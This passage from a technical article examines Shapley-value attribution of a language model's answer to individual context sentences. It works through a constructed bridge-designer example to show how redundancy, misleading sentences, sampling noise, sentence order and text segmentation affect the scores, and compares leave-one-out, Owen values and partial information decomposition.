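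Similarity scores also distort the attribution. Most embeddings place "Sweden" and "Norway" close together, so a coalition that leads the model to name the wrong country can still get much of the credit for the right one. A sentence that doubles the answer's probability without changing the output gets no credit. The model also has to generate a whole new answer for each coalition, and if it samples its tokens, $v(S)$ varies from run to run.

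A second model, the judge, can grade each new answer. It also needs only text, and it can recognise "She was Norwegian" as equivalent to "Norway". However, its mistakes enter $v$ and appear as contributions of sentences. Shapley values average differences in $v$, so a step from 2 to 4 has to mean as much as a step from 8 to 10, which the judge's scale doesn't guarantee.

For questions with a known answer, the simplest grade is whether the model got it right. Trinh and colleagues prefer this to likelihood as a sign of knowledge because it tests whether the model can use a fact to solve a task. When Qwen3-32B, an open model, saw only the passage that TracLLM ranked first, it recovered 86% of the accuracy gained from the full context. Removing that passage from the full context lost only 25% of the gain. These figures are averages over many questions, but for a single answer, each coalition's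 grade can only be 0 or 1.

### What is explained and what stays fixed

The scores also depend on which answer we explain. Most work uses the model's own answer, because the aim is to find out why the model wrote it. When the model is wrong, a reference answer known to be correct is also useful. If the model had answered "Sweden", the scores for "Sweden" would show which sentences led it to that answer. We could also compute scores for "Norway", the correct answer, which would be positive for sentences that favoured it and negative for those that worked against it.

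We can also ask why the model preferred "Sweden" to "Norway". The value function is then the log-probability of "Sweden" minus that of "Norway", less the same difference with no context. Because Shapley values are linear in the value function, a sentence's score for this contrast is its score for "Sweden" minus its score for "Norway". Nguyen cites a study by Yin and Neubig in which attributions for such contrasts were more interpretable than attributions for a single answer.

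When the target is one claim in a longer response, the scores depend on the words before it. Suppose the model had written "The designer was Clara Webb, who was born in Norway", and we explain only the last word, with the rest fixed. The response already connects the bridge to Webb, so sentence A adds no information. If either B or C alone now raises the probability of "Norway" from 1/32 to 1/2, A's score falls from 2 bits to 0, and B and C rise from 1 bit to 2 each. A still influenced the response through the words "Clara Webb", and scoring the whole response would recover that influence.

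Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example of the same problem, in which a response states a man's year of birth and then his age. The context supports both statements, but the age follows from the year already in the response, so the context may get almost no credit for the age.

A different mistake can occur when the response's earlier words are eligible for credit. In Nguyen's experiment, they received 29% of the total attribution, compared with 25% for the question. Someone investigating a false name in a summary might see most of the credit go to the words just before it and conclude that the source document played no part. Nguyen calls this the "self-attribution fallacy". When he kept the earlier words in the input but made them ineligible for credit, the ranking of the prompt's tokens also changed. The new and original rankings had a correlation of 0.63, and nearly half of the top five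 tokens were different.

To prevent such misreadings, he proposes that every attribution come with an "attribution contract" that states five things. For the bridge example, these would be as follows.

| Part of the contract | Bridge example |
|---|---|
| Score | log-probability of the answer, measured from its no-context value |
| What is held fixed | the question and the words of the answer |
| Output being explained | "Norway" |
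| Process that generates it | one token after another, left to right |
| Features that can receive credit | sentences A, B, C and D |

The process has to be specified because some language models generate text differently. Diffusion models, for example, can start from masked text and fill it in over several steps, so one can ask which step determined a word as well as which part of the prompt did.

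A fair test of an attribution should change the features that can receive credit and recompute the score that the attribution explains. In the bridge example, this means deleting sentences with high Shapley values and measuring the probability of "Norway" again. Asking the model for a new answer and checking whether it is correct would measure a different score.

Nguyen leaves the choice of contract to the user, since it depends on the purpose of the explanation. The proposal is sensible, and much of the disagreement between methods probably comes from unstated differences in their contracts. But none of the contract's five parts covers how to remove a sentence from the context, and that choice also changes $v$.

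### Taking a sentence out

Deletion is the simplest method, but it can change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and a third sentence says where "he" sometimes travels. In the full text, "he" refers to Charlie, but if the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "he" refers to John and the third sentence becomes false.

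The bridge example avoids this by repeating Webb's name. If sentence B were "She was born in Norway", deleting A would leave "She" with no one to refer to. A's score would then combine the value of naming the designer with the value of making B understandable. The problem is worse for Shapley values than for leave-one-out scores, which remove only one sentence at a time. The coalitions in the Shapley formula are missing, on average, half of the other sentences.

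One remedy is to replace pronouns with names before scoring. Another is to treat closely linked sentences as a single player, though they then can't be scored separately. MExGen limits how many parts it removes at once, which keeps the altered texts close to the original. Because this leaves out the smaller coalitions, it only approximates the Shapley value.

When a context contained several titled documents, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept each document's title as long as any of the document's sentences remained. Under this rule, the first sentence of a document to join a coalition also adds the title. Each sentence of the document is equally likely to join first, so Shapley values would split the effect of the title alone equally among them.

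A placeholder such as "[sentence removed]" shows the model where text is missing and makes the model less likely to link "he" to the wrong man. But the model may react to the placeholder, perhaps by refusing to answer from an incomplete text, and the fall in probability would count towards the missing sentence's value. A more elaborate option is to fill the gap with plausible text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried this for single words, using a language model to suggest replacements, and found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string.

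With access to the model's internals, one can leave the sentence in place and block the model's attention to it, so the remaining sentences keep their original positions. Attention is how a language model uses earlier tokens when it processes a later one. If the block stops only the answer from attending to sentence A, information from A can still reach the answer through later sentences, which the model used A to interpret. If it stops every later token from attending to A, the result is much like deletion, and the pronouns lose their referents again.

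### What the model already knows

A probability can't exceed 1, so the scores can't add up to more than $-\log_2 p(r \mid Q)$, which is 5 bits in the bridge example. If the model had given "Norway" a probability of 1/4 without any context and 1/2 with all of it, the scores would have added up to only 1 bit. As the total approaches zero, percentage shares become meaningless, because small positive and negative scores can each be many times larger than their sum.

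The wording of the no-context prompt matters too. Suppose the other prompts include an instruction to answer from the text, but the no-context prompt omits it, and that alone raises the probability of "Norway" from 1/32 to 1/16. The total falls by 1 bit. The empty coalition has weight $1/n$ in every sentence's score, so each of the four sentences loses a quarter of a bit. The scores become 1.75 for A, 0.75 each for B and C, and −0.25 for D. D, the sentence about the bridge's colour, now seems to count against the answer only because the no-context prompt lacks the instruction. The instructions should therefore be the same for every coalition, including the empty one.

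In the experiment where Trinh and colleagues taught models the contents of documents, they used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with a context of six passages. Three passages came from the training documents and three from documents that the researchers held back. Training raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy without any context from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

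Scores fell after training for every method except TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal representations of tokens instead of the answer's probability. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, but its rankings changed about as much as those of the other methods.

The researchers then tested whether the scores could identify passages the model had been trained on. They adapted each method to label a passage as already known if its score was relatively low. The best method labelled 52% of passages correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

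This result is unsurprising because the test used only questions that the model could answer without context after the training, so even the three unfamiliar passages probably had little left to add. A low score could then mean that the model had learned the passage, or that it could answer without it for some other reason. Trinh and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that deleting a passage from the context doesn't delete what the model has learned. They also acknowledge that a short round of extra training is only a stand-in for the original training, whose data the models' developers haven't published.

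Reporting the no-context probability next to the scores would resolve part of the ambiguity. If the answer's probability is low without context and much higher with the full context, prior knowledge can't explain the answer, and a sentence with a low score added little to what the other sentences supplied.

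## Symmetry, redundancy and irrelevance applied to sentences

In the bridge example, B and C meet the symmetry condition and score 1 bit each, while D meets the irrelevance condition and scores 0. Real sentences seldom meet either condition exactly, but the Shapley formula also limits the scores of sentences that come close. Redundancy is harder to deal with because none of the four axioms covers it.

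### Sentences with the same effect

To compare two sentences $i$ and $j$, we can subtract one Shapley formula from the other. The terms pair up by coalition, which leaves

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\})\right].$$

The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the difference in scores is a weighted average of how much more $i$ is worth than $j$ when each is added to the same set of other sentences. B and C are each worth 1 bit without A and 4 bits with A, so every bracket is 0 and their scores are equal.

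If swapping one sentence for the other never changes the value by more than $\varepsilon$, their scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose C's wording made it slightly less effective than B, so that C was worth 0.9 bits alone and 3.8 bits with A. Replacing C with B would then raise the value by 0.1 bits without A and 0.2 bits with A, so B would score 0.15 bits more than C.

*Shapley Context Pruning* states the symmetry axiom for context sentences and adds that it "naturally handles semantically duplicated retrievals". This is an overstatement, because two sentences with the same meaning satisfy the axiom's condition only if the model responds to them in the same way. Naudot and colleagues' proof for parts of a prompt likewise starts from observed contributions. Equal treatment also doesn't guarantee credit, since leave-one-out gives both copies, B and C, a score of 0.

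### Small effects and misleading sentences

Suppose a sentence never changes the value of any coalition by more than $\varepsilon$ in either direction. Its Shapley value is an average of numbers between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so

$$|v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } S \text{ without } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |\phi_i(v)| \le \varepsilon.$$

If mentioning the bridge's colour shifted the value by at most 0.02 bits, D would score between −0.02 and 0.02. *Shapley Context Pruning* uses the same reasoning to bound the error that a learned value function causes in the scores. If the learned value of every coalition is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, every marginal contribution is within $2\varepsilon$ of its true value, and so is every score.

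A sentence can score 0 without being a null player, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose sentence F reads, "An architect born in Norway often gets the credit for the Alder Bridge by mistake." Without A, F might add 1 bit by linking the bridge to Norway. With A, it might subtract 1 bit by hinting that the real designer came from somewhere else. A comes before F in half of all orders, so F scores 0 even though it changes the value of every coalition it joins. Including F also lowers A's score from 2 bits to 1, because A now changes F's contribution from +1 bit to −1 bit. If $v$ never falls when a sentence is added, no contribution is negative, so only a null player can score 0.

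A sentence that mostly does harm scores below zero. The guidebook sentence that gives Webb's birthplace as Sweden scored −1 bit when it halved the probability of "Norway" in every coalition. Suppose instead that it removes 1 bit only in coalitions where the model could otherwise work out the answer, which takes A and at least one of B and C. Its leave-one-out score is still −1, but its Shapley value is only −5/12, because it follows A and at least one of B and C in 5/12 of the orders. The rest of the lost bit reduces the other scores, by 5/12 for A and 1/12 each for B and C. The negative sign correctly marks the sentence as harmful, but reading −5/12 as the gain from deleting it underestimates that gain by more than half.

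*Shapley Context Pruning* states that a sentence that never changes the quality of the answer "receives zero score and is pruned first", but a misleading sentence with a negative score would be pruned before it. In the paper's painkiller example, the sentence giving an outdated dose scores −0.8, while the unrelated sentences score about 0.

### What counts as a copy

*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020), which proposes a way to rank the inputs of a predictive model, gives a usable definition of a duplicate. Sentences $i$ and $j$ are duplicates if

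$$v(S\cup\{i,j\}) = v(S\cup\{i\}) = v(S\cup\{j\}) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}.$$

The second equality is the condition for symmetry. The first adds that the two sentences together are worth no more than either one alone. B and C satisfy both equalities, but two halves of a clue that make sense only together satisfy just the second.

Logical redundancy is different from duplication. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) writes the support for an output as a logical formula and simplifies it before dividing the credit. If B is enough alone, "A and B, or B" simplifies to "B", and A gets nothing. The irrelevance axiom would give the same result, since A makes no difference to whether the output has support. The formula for the bridge, "A and B, or A and C", doesn't simplify this way, so both copies, B and C,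 remain and share the credit.

Repeated facts occur in real documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) used 157 facts from long documents to test methods that hide part of a page and check whether the answer changes. Of these facts, 59 had a copy, and for 56 of those the copy was on another page.

One could require an attribution rule to give copies of a sentence equal credit, give each copy some credit, give no credit to a sentence that others can replace, or keep the total credit for a fact the same however often the text repeats it. These requirements are easy to confuse, and the Shapley value meets only some of them.

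Equal credit follows from symmetry. A copy also keeps some credit if it is worth something alone and $v$ never falls when sentences are added. The empty coalition has weight $1/n$ and no other contribution is negative, so

$$\phi_i(v) \ge \frac{v(\{i\})}{n}.$$

This guarantees B a score of at least 1/4 bit, and it scores 1 bit. Both conditions are necessary. Sentence F is worth 1 bit alone but scores 0 because it lowers the value of some coalitions.

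Overlapping sentences can differ in quality. *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit among the sources behind an AI-written search answer, is designed to give more credit to the more relevant of two overlapping sources. It scores how well each source supports each key point of the answer. For each key point, the value of a set of sources is the highest score in the set. If two sources support a point with scores of 0.6 and 1, they share the first 0.6 equally and the better source gets the remaining 0.4, so their Shapley values are 0.3 and 0.7. Leave-one-out would give them 0 and 0.4, leaving the overlap of 0.6 unassigned.

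### No credit for replaceable sentences

Some researchers want a sentence to score 0 if it adds nothing to the rest of the context. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) builds a method called RISE on this principle. RISE scores each part of the context by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distributions with and without that part, keeping all the other parts present. Under standard conditions, the score is zero exactly when the output doesn't depend on that part given the rest, as when the part is an exact copy of another.

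*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026), a paper on how to tell whether one AI model duplicates others, gives an example in which Shapley values don't reveal redundancy. Two models with identical responses are worth 1 each on their own and 1 together. Each gets a Shapley value of 1/2, although the other makes it redundant.

This is correct, but every efficient rule has the same problem, because none can always deny credit to everything replaceable. If each model scores 0 because the other could replace it, the scores sum to 0, whereas efficiency requires them to sum to the whole value, which is 1.

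Leave-one-out does not assign this credit, so its scores for the bridge example sum to 1 bit less than the total. If the context did not include C, deleting B would reduce the value from 4 bits to 0, and B would score 4. Adding a sentence that agrees with B reduces that score to 0. *Shapley Context Pruning* describes this as mistaking a duplicated sentence for a null player.

The zeros are valid only for one deletion at a time. Someone who removed both B and C because each scored 0 would be left with A and D, which are worth nothing. If A had a copy too, every sentence would score 0, even though the context is worth 4 bits. Rescaling the scores to add up to 4 wouldn't help in that case, and in the original example it would give all 4 bits to A, which doesn't mention Norway. Leave-one-out does, however, directly measure whether a single sentence can be removed safely.

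The same weakness can distort tests that compare attribution methods. *One Fact, Many Places* examined a benchmark that hides each element of a page in turn, treats the one whose removal makes the answer least likely as the correct source, and filters out ambiguous cases. The benchmark kept 78 of the 115 questions whose fact appeared only once (68%), but only 11 of the 30 whose fact had a copy (37%). The second group is small, but the gap is large, and it is to be expected, since hiding one copy leaves another in view. A method can therefore do well on such a benchmark without having to handle much repetition.

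### How a copy changes the total

Without C, A would have a Shapley value of 1.5 bits, the average of the 0 bits it adds when it comes first and the 3 it adds when it comes second. B would have 2.5 bits, the average of 1 and 4. With C in the context, A has 2 bits, and B and C have 2 between them. Repeating the birthplace has moved half a bit from the sentences that state it to the sentence that names the designer.

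Adding more copies shifts more of the credit from the copies to A. A adds 3 bits unless it comes before every copy, which happens in $1/(k+1)$ of the orders when there are $k$ copies. A's score is therefore $3k/(k+1)$, and the copies share the rest of the 4 bits.

| Sentences stating the birthplace | A | Each such sentence | All of them together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
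| 3 | 2.25 | 0.58 | 1.75 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 0.14 | 1.3 |

*What makes you unique?* (2021) derives the same result for Shapley values that measure how much each variable helps identify someone in a data set. Its example of near-copies is a person's email address and mobile phone number. In a data set with only two variables, the second variable's score is the average of its effect alone and its effect given the first. Adding a copy of the first variable changes the weights on these effects to one third and two thirds. For A, the effects are 0 and 3 bits, which gives the rise from 1.5 to 2.

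Copying can also raise a source's total. Suppose a guidebook and a newspaper each state the full answer, so that either one alone, or both together, is worth 4 bits. Each gets 2 bits. If the guidebook's sentence appears twice, the three interchangeable sentences get 4/3 bits each, and the guidebook's total rises to 8/3 bits. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that copying data always favours the seller who does it in submodular games, in which a player never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller group within it. The seller's total rises with each copy, though by less each time, so anyone paid by Shapley value has a reason to repeat themselves.

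In submodular games, leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, give no such reward. With two guidebook sentences, the Banzhaf value gives each sentence 1 bit. The guidebook's total stays at 2 bits, but the newspaper's score falls from 2 bits to 1, so the scores add up to only 3 of the 4 bits.

The bridge example isn't submodular, because B adds 1 bit to an empty context but 4 bits to A. Whether a copy raises or lowers a source's total depends on the Harsanyi dividend. For two sources worth $v_1$ and $v_2$ separately and $v_{12}$ together, the dividend of the pair is

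$$c = v_{12} - v_1 - v_2 .$$

In a random ordering, source 2 adds $v_2$ if it comes before source 1 and $v_2 + c$ if it comes after. Adding one copy of source 1 raises the chance that source 2 comes after at least one version of it from 1/2 to 2/3, so source 2's score changes by $c/6$. The copy doesn't change the overall value, so the combined score of source 1 and its copy must change by $-c/6$. In the bridge example, $c$ is 3, so the birthplace's total falls by half a bit. For the guidebook and the newspaper, $c$ is −4, so the guidebook's total rises by 2/3 of a bit.

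Something similar happens in databases. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) discusses how to measure the responsibility of each stored fact for the answer to a yes-or-no query. The relevant facts share a total of 1, so adding a new relevant fact changes the scores of all the others. The paper gives this sensitivity as one reason to doubt that efficiency is the right requirement in that setting.

*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* proposes a rule that drops efficiency and scores each sentence by its largest marginal contribution to any coalition. Adding a copy then changes no other sentence's score. If the coalition to which A adds most contains the copy, A adds just as much when the original replaces it. A therefore scores 3 bits and B scores 4, with or without C. However, C also scores 4, so the fact's combined score doubles, and the scores add up to 11 bits in a context worth 4.

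### Grouping copies with the Owen value

The Owen value, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, keeps both the sum and the fact's total fixed. It takes a grouping of the sentences and averages only over orders in which the members of each group are consecutive. If B and C form a group, the orders B, A, C and C, A, B are excluded because A separates the copies. Four orders of A, B and C remain, and D again makes no difference.

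| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

B and C together now score 2.5 bits, as B did before C was added. The same holds for any number of copies, because a group's total equals the Shapley value it would have as a single player, and a group of copies contributes exactly as much as one copy. Grouping the guidebook's two sentences likewise returns the guidebook's total to 2 bits.

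| Rule | A and B, without C | A, B and C | Sum with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 3, 4 | 3, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Largest marginal contribution | 3, 4 | 3, 4, 4 | 11 |
| Shapley value | 1.5, 2.5 | 2, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Owen value with B and C grouped | 1.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.25, 1.25 | 4 |

Someone has to choose the groups, and the choice affects the scores. If A and B came from one document and C from another, it would be natural to group by document, and the Owen value would give A 2.25 bits, B 1.25 and C 0.5. B and C have identical effects, yet B scores more than twice as much because it shares a group with A. Under the Owen value, interchangeable sentences are certain to get equal scores only if they are in the same group. To keep repetition from changing a fact's total score, one has to group sentences by what they state.

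Software can propose such groups. *Document Valuation in LLM Summaries* (2025) clusters product reviews by the similarity of their embeddings and computes Shapley values for the clusters, chiefly to save computation. Embedding similarity is only a rough measure of redundancy. "Clara Webb was born in Norway" and "Clara Webb was born in Sweden" would probably end up in the same cluster, and its score would combine the effects of a helpful sentence and a misleading one.

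### Separate terms for redundancy and synergy

In information theory, partial information decomposition (PID) reports redundancy as a quantity of its own instead of dividing it among the sources. For two sources it splits their joint information about a target into four terms: the information unique to each source ($U_1$ and $U_2$), the redundant information that either one supplies ($R$), and the synergistic information available only from both ($S$). Source 1 alone then provides $U_1 + R$, and adds $U_1 + S$ when it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two:

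$$\phi_1 = U_1 + \frac{R + S}{2}.$$

For two sources, each one's Shapley value is its unique contribution plus half of the redundancy $R$ and half of the synergy $S$. The pair's Harsanyi dividend is $S - R$, so *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) argues that what game theorists call synergy is synergy minus redundancy. If a pair has a lot of both, they can cancel and leave a dividend near zero.

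Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) applied PID to text in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, using a language model's probabilities. They took 325 claims from student essays, each supported by two premises, and measured how much the premises, separately and together, raised the probability of the claim. The Shapley values in the table are calculated from their published examples with the formula above. All figures are in bits per token.

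| Claim | Unique to each premise | Redundant | Synergistic | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dancing matters in every culture | 0.00 and 0.10 | 3.76 | 0.88 | 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Keeping up the pace is important | −0.78 and 0.30 | 0.00 | 2.61 | 0.5 and 1.6 |
| Protecting endangered animals can do good | 2.08 and −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.1 and −0.2 |

The first premise about dancing and the first about animal care have similar Shapley values for different reasons. The dancing premise mostly repeats information in the other premise of its pair, while the animal care premise is the only useful one in its pair. Across all 325 claims, redundancy averaged 0.63 bits, synergy 0.32 bits and each unique term about 0.2 bits. About 70% of the information was therefore redundancy or synergy, which the Shapley value splits equally between the two premises without distinguishing one from the other.

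These figures depend on the definition of redundancy. Goodall and colleagues define it as the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide separately. If two independent sources each supply a different bit of a two-bit target, they share no information, but this definition gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy. Researchers have proposed an "identity axiom" to exclude such results, but Ay and colleagues explain that no PID measure can satisfy it together with the framework's original axioms, which include a ban on negative terms. Their own decomposition avoids the conflict because it has no redundancy term, and it splits a shared bit equally between the two sources.

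The number of PID terms also grows quickly, from 4 for two sources to 18 for three and 166 for four, while the four sentences about the bridge have only 15 Harsanyi dividends and four Shapley values. For more than two premises, Goodall and colleagues therefore used a single number, the value of all the premises together minus the sum of their separate values. It is positive when synergy dominates and doesn't depend on how one defines redundancy. The bridge context scores 4 − 2 = 2 bits. The essays averaged −0.34 bits per token for claims with two premises, −0.87 with three and −1.41 with four.

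For two premises, this number is the Harsanyi dividend $c$, so its sign determines how repeating one premise changes the total credit for that premise. It was positive for 32% of the two-premise claims. In those cases, as with the bridge, an exact copy that gave the model no new information would lower the total credit. In most of the others, the copy would raise it.

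## Where a real language model breaks the axioms' conditions

The Shapley formula requires $v$ to give each set of sentences one fixed number. If the model writes a new answer for each set, that number can change from one run to the next. It can also change with the order of the sentences, and the sets themselves depend on how the text is split into sentences.

### Answers that vary from run to run

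The log-probability of a fixed answer hardly varies between runs, because a forward pass involves no random choices. Sampled answers do vary, and *llmSHAP* (Naudot et al.) studies how this affects the axioms.

The Shapley formula uses the value of each coalition more than once. Suppose the context contains only A and B, and $v$ is 1 if the model's sampled answer is "Norway" and 0 otherwise. The value of the full context appears in both A's score and B's. If we run the model separately for each score, it might answer "Norway" for A's and "Sweden" for B's. If the model doesn't answer "Norway" for any smaller coalition, A scores 1/2 and B scores 0. The scores add up to 1/2, although the value of any single answer is either 0 or 1.

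Efficiency still holds on average. Each score is a weighted sum of grades, so its expected value is the Shapley value computed from the expected grades. These expected values add up to the expected gain from the full context. Fresh samples therefore make the total noisy but don't bias it.

Naudot and colleagues' remedy is to run the model once for each coalition, then cache the result and reuse it. The cached values form an ordinary value function, so all four axioms hold. Caching also reduces the number of runs for a ten-part prompt from 10,240 to 1,024. However, they warn that caching may make the model look less random than it is.

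However, the stored values are one random draw. The full context and the full context without D are different coalitions, so each has its own stored answer, which is "Norway" half the time. In a quarter of cases, only the answer with D is right, which alone adds 1/4 to D's score. Over many draws, D's score averages 0 but has a standard deviation of about 0.21. The expected scores are 0.29 for A and 0.09 each for B and C, so a single set of stored answers can easily rank the bridge's colour above the designer's country of birth.

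The scores add up exactly in every such draw, so a correct total doesn't show that they are reliable. D can also get a nonzero score despite being irrelevant, because it appears to have an effect in the stored answers.

Sampling each coalition many times reduces the noise. With 100 answers per coalition, the standard deviation of D's score falls to about 0.02. Naudot and colleagues say that repeated sampling doesn't restore efficiency, which is true if each use of a coalition gets a new batch of answers. Storing each coalition's average and reusing it reduces the noise and makes the scores sum exactly to the total.

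They also examined a sliding window, which reduces the number of model runs by changing the cooperative game. It takes a few neighbouring parts of the prompt at a time, keeps all the others in place and computes Shapley values within the window. A part's final score is its average over the windows that contain it. Null players still score 0, but efficiency and symmetry can fail even if the model is deterministic.

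Suppose the bridge text has the order B, C, A, D, and the window covers two sentences.

| Window | B | C | A | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C | 2 | 2 | | |
| C, A | | 0 | 3 | |
| A, D | | | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The scores sum to 6 bits, although the value of the whole context is 4 bits. B and C have the same effects, but B's score is twice C's because B is at the edge of the text and belongs to only one window. C also belongs to a second window, where it scores zero because B is always present.

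The first version of the paper proves the same point with a four-part game, but its figures (1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0) leave out everything outside the window. The paper's algorithm keeps those parts in, which gives 1, 1, 3/4 and 1/2. The conclusion still holds, because the total is then 3.25 instead of 2 and two interchangeable parts get different scores.

Naudot and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini guess a disease from a list of 4 to 10 symptoms. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to a low 0.2. The value of a set of symptoms was the similarity between the embeddings of the answer given that set and the original answer. They compared each method's scores with Shapley values computed without caching. Agreement was most stable for the cached Shapley values, less stable for a method using a window of three symptoms, and fluctuated notably for leave-one-out. Computing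 time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for the full Shapley calculation, cached or not, and roughly linearly for the other two methods. The uncached scores also came from random answers, so even an error-free method would have disagreed with them somewhat.

### The position of a sentence in the text

Showing each coalition's sentences in their original order keeps the value function fixed, but two copies of a sentence may have different effects because they are in different places. If we delete sentences without leaving a placeholder, adjacent word-for-word copies are exactly interchangeable, since removing either one leaves the same text. Copies further apart can have different effects when added to any coalition that includes a sentence between them.

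Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured how much a document's position affects accuracy. They gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and tested that document in five positions from first to last. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, for four of their eight models.

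| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models did best when the document came at the beginning or the end. The effect of position is much smaller than it used to be. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points when the document was in the middle. With 500 questions per language, a gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions, and chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of five positions.

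These averages don't measure how much position affects $v$ for a single question. Moving a document could help with some questions and hurt with others, or shift an answer's probability by several bits without changing which answer the model gives. Models that reason at length before answering were less sensitive to position, but that may not help here, because computing a fixed answer's probability directly means scoring it without letting the model reason first.

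The favoured positions also vary between models. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used regression to estimate how strongly bias in a document at each position carries over into the answer. For gender bias, early documents had the most weight in Llama and later ones had the most in Qwen, while the weights were more even in Gemma and Mistral.

A context of two sentences shows the options for dealing with order. The first sentence, G, is "The next sentence is about the bridge's designer", and the second, B, is "Clara Webb was born in Norway." In this order they are worth 4 bits together. In the reverse order they are worth only 1 bit, the same as B alone, because G has no next sentence to refer to. G alone is worth 0 bits.

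Keeping the original order gives G 1.5 bits and B 2.5. This is the right choice for explaining the answer to the text as written, but it doesn't separate what a sentence contributes from what its position contributes. If the text had B first, G would score 0, like the sentence about the bridge's colour, even though G would be useful in a different place.

Another option is to average over the possible orders of the text. In *OrdShap* (2025), Hill, Hill and colleagues show that this amounts to taking the Shapley value of a new value function,

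$$\bar v(S) = \text{the average of } v \text{ over all arrangements of the sentences in } S.$$

All four axioms hold for $\bar v$, and exact copies are interchangeable wherever they appeared in the original. However, the scores add up to the average value of the shuffled contexts. In the example, this average is 2.5 bits, with 0.75 for G and 1.75 for B, but the text the model read was worth 4 bits. Shuffling also breaks links such as pronouns, much as deletion does.

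Hill and colleagues also calculate each element's score at every position and fit a straight line to the results. A positive slope means that the element raises the output more when it comes later. The slope would miss the pattern that Li and colleagues found, because a sentence that matters most at the beginning and the end can have a slope near 0. The scores for individual positions would still show this pattern.

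The remaining option is to add players for order to the game. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (Lu and Datta, 2022) gives each element of a sequence two players, one for its presence and one for its position. When a coalition lacks some order players, the method shuffles their elements among the free positions and averages the results. In another version, an order player preserves an element's order relative to others instead of its exact position. The axioms apply to the enlarged game, so the scores for presence and order together add up to the value of the original text.

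| Treatment of order | G | B | Order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order kept | 1.5 | 2.5 | | 4 |
| Average over text orders | 0.75 | 1.75 | | 2.5 |
| Order as players (exact places) | 1.375 | 2.375 | 0.25 | 4 |

The right order is worth 1.5 bits more than a random one, but the two order players get only 0.25 bits between them. Each order player adds value only if it joins third, after both sentences and before the other order player, which happens in a twelfth of the possible joining sequences. The sentences get most of the credit for their order because it is worth nothing without both of them.

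Lu and Datta used the method on models that classify whether one sentence implies another. "The doctors visited the lawyers" doesn't imply "The lawyers visited the doctors", but BERT, an early language model, often labelled such pairs "implies". On average, the presence of the words contributed 1.01 towards that label, and their order contributed only 0.60 against it.

Training on extra examples with inverted sentences raised the model's accuracy from 58% to 67% on a test set that mixes such pairs with pairs where the first sentence does imply the second. The contribution of presence fell to 0.36, but the contribution of order barely changed, which suggested that the model had merely learned to answer "implies" less often when the sentences shared words. Lu and Datta tested this by pairing each sentence with itself, where "implies" is always correct. The model's accuracy on these pairs was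 100% before the extra training and 64% after it. A model retrained in a different way gave order more weight and scored 94%. Scoring order separately revealed the first retrained model's fault, whereas ordinary Shapley values had looked the same for both retrained models.

Order doesn't always matter this much. When Hill and colleagues rearranged the sentences of film reviews, a small model's predictions of whether the reviews were positive hardly changed. Their order-averaged scores did about as well as ordinary Shapley estimates at finding the important sentences. The order of hospital records had a larger effect on predictions about patients. Both papers tested small classifiers, so they don't show how much order would matter when a current model answers questions from a long context.

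### Where to cut the text

The axioms apply once someone has chosen the players, and they don't determine how scores should change when the same text is divided differently. Merging B and C into one sentence lowers A's score from 2 bits to 1.5, even though the model reads the same words. Other divisions change the scores differently. The last row of the table assumes that each half of A is useless without the other.

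| How the text is cut | Scores in bits |
|---|---|
| Four sentences | A 2, B 1, C 1, D 0 |
| B and C joined | A 1.5, B and C 2.5, D 0 |
| A and B joined | A and B 3.5, C 0.5, D 0 |
| A cut in half | each half of A 1.25, B 0.75, C 0.75, D 0 |

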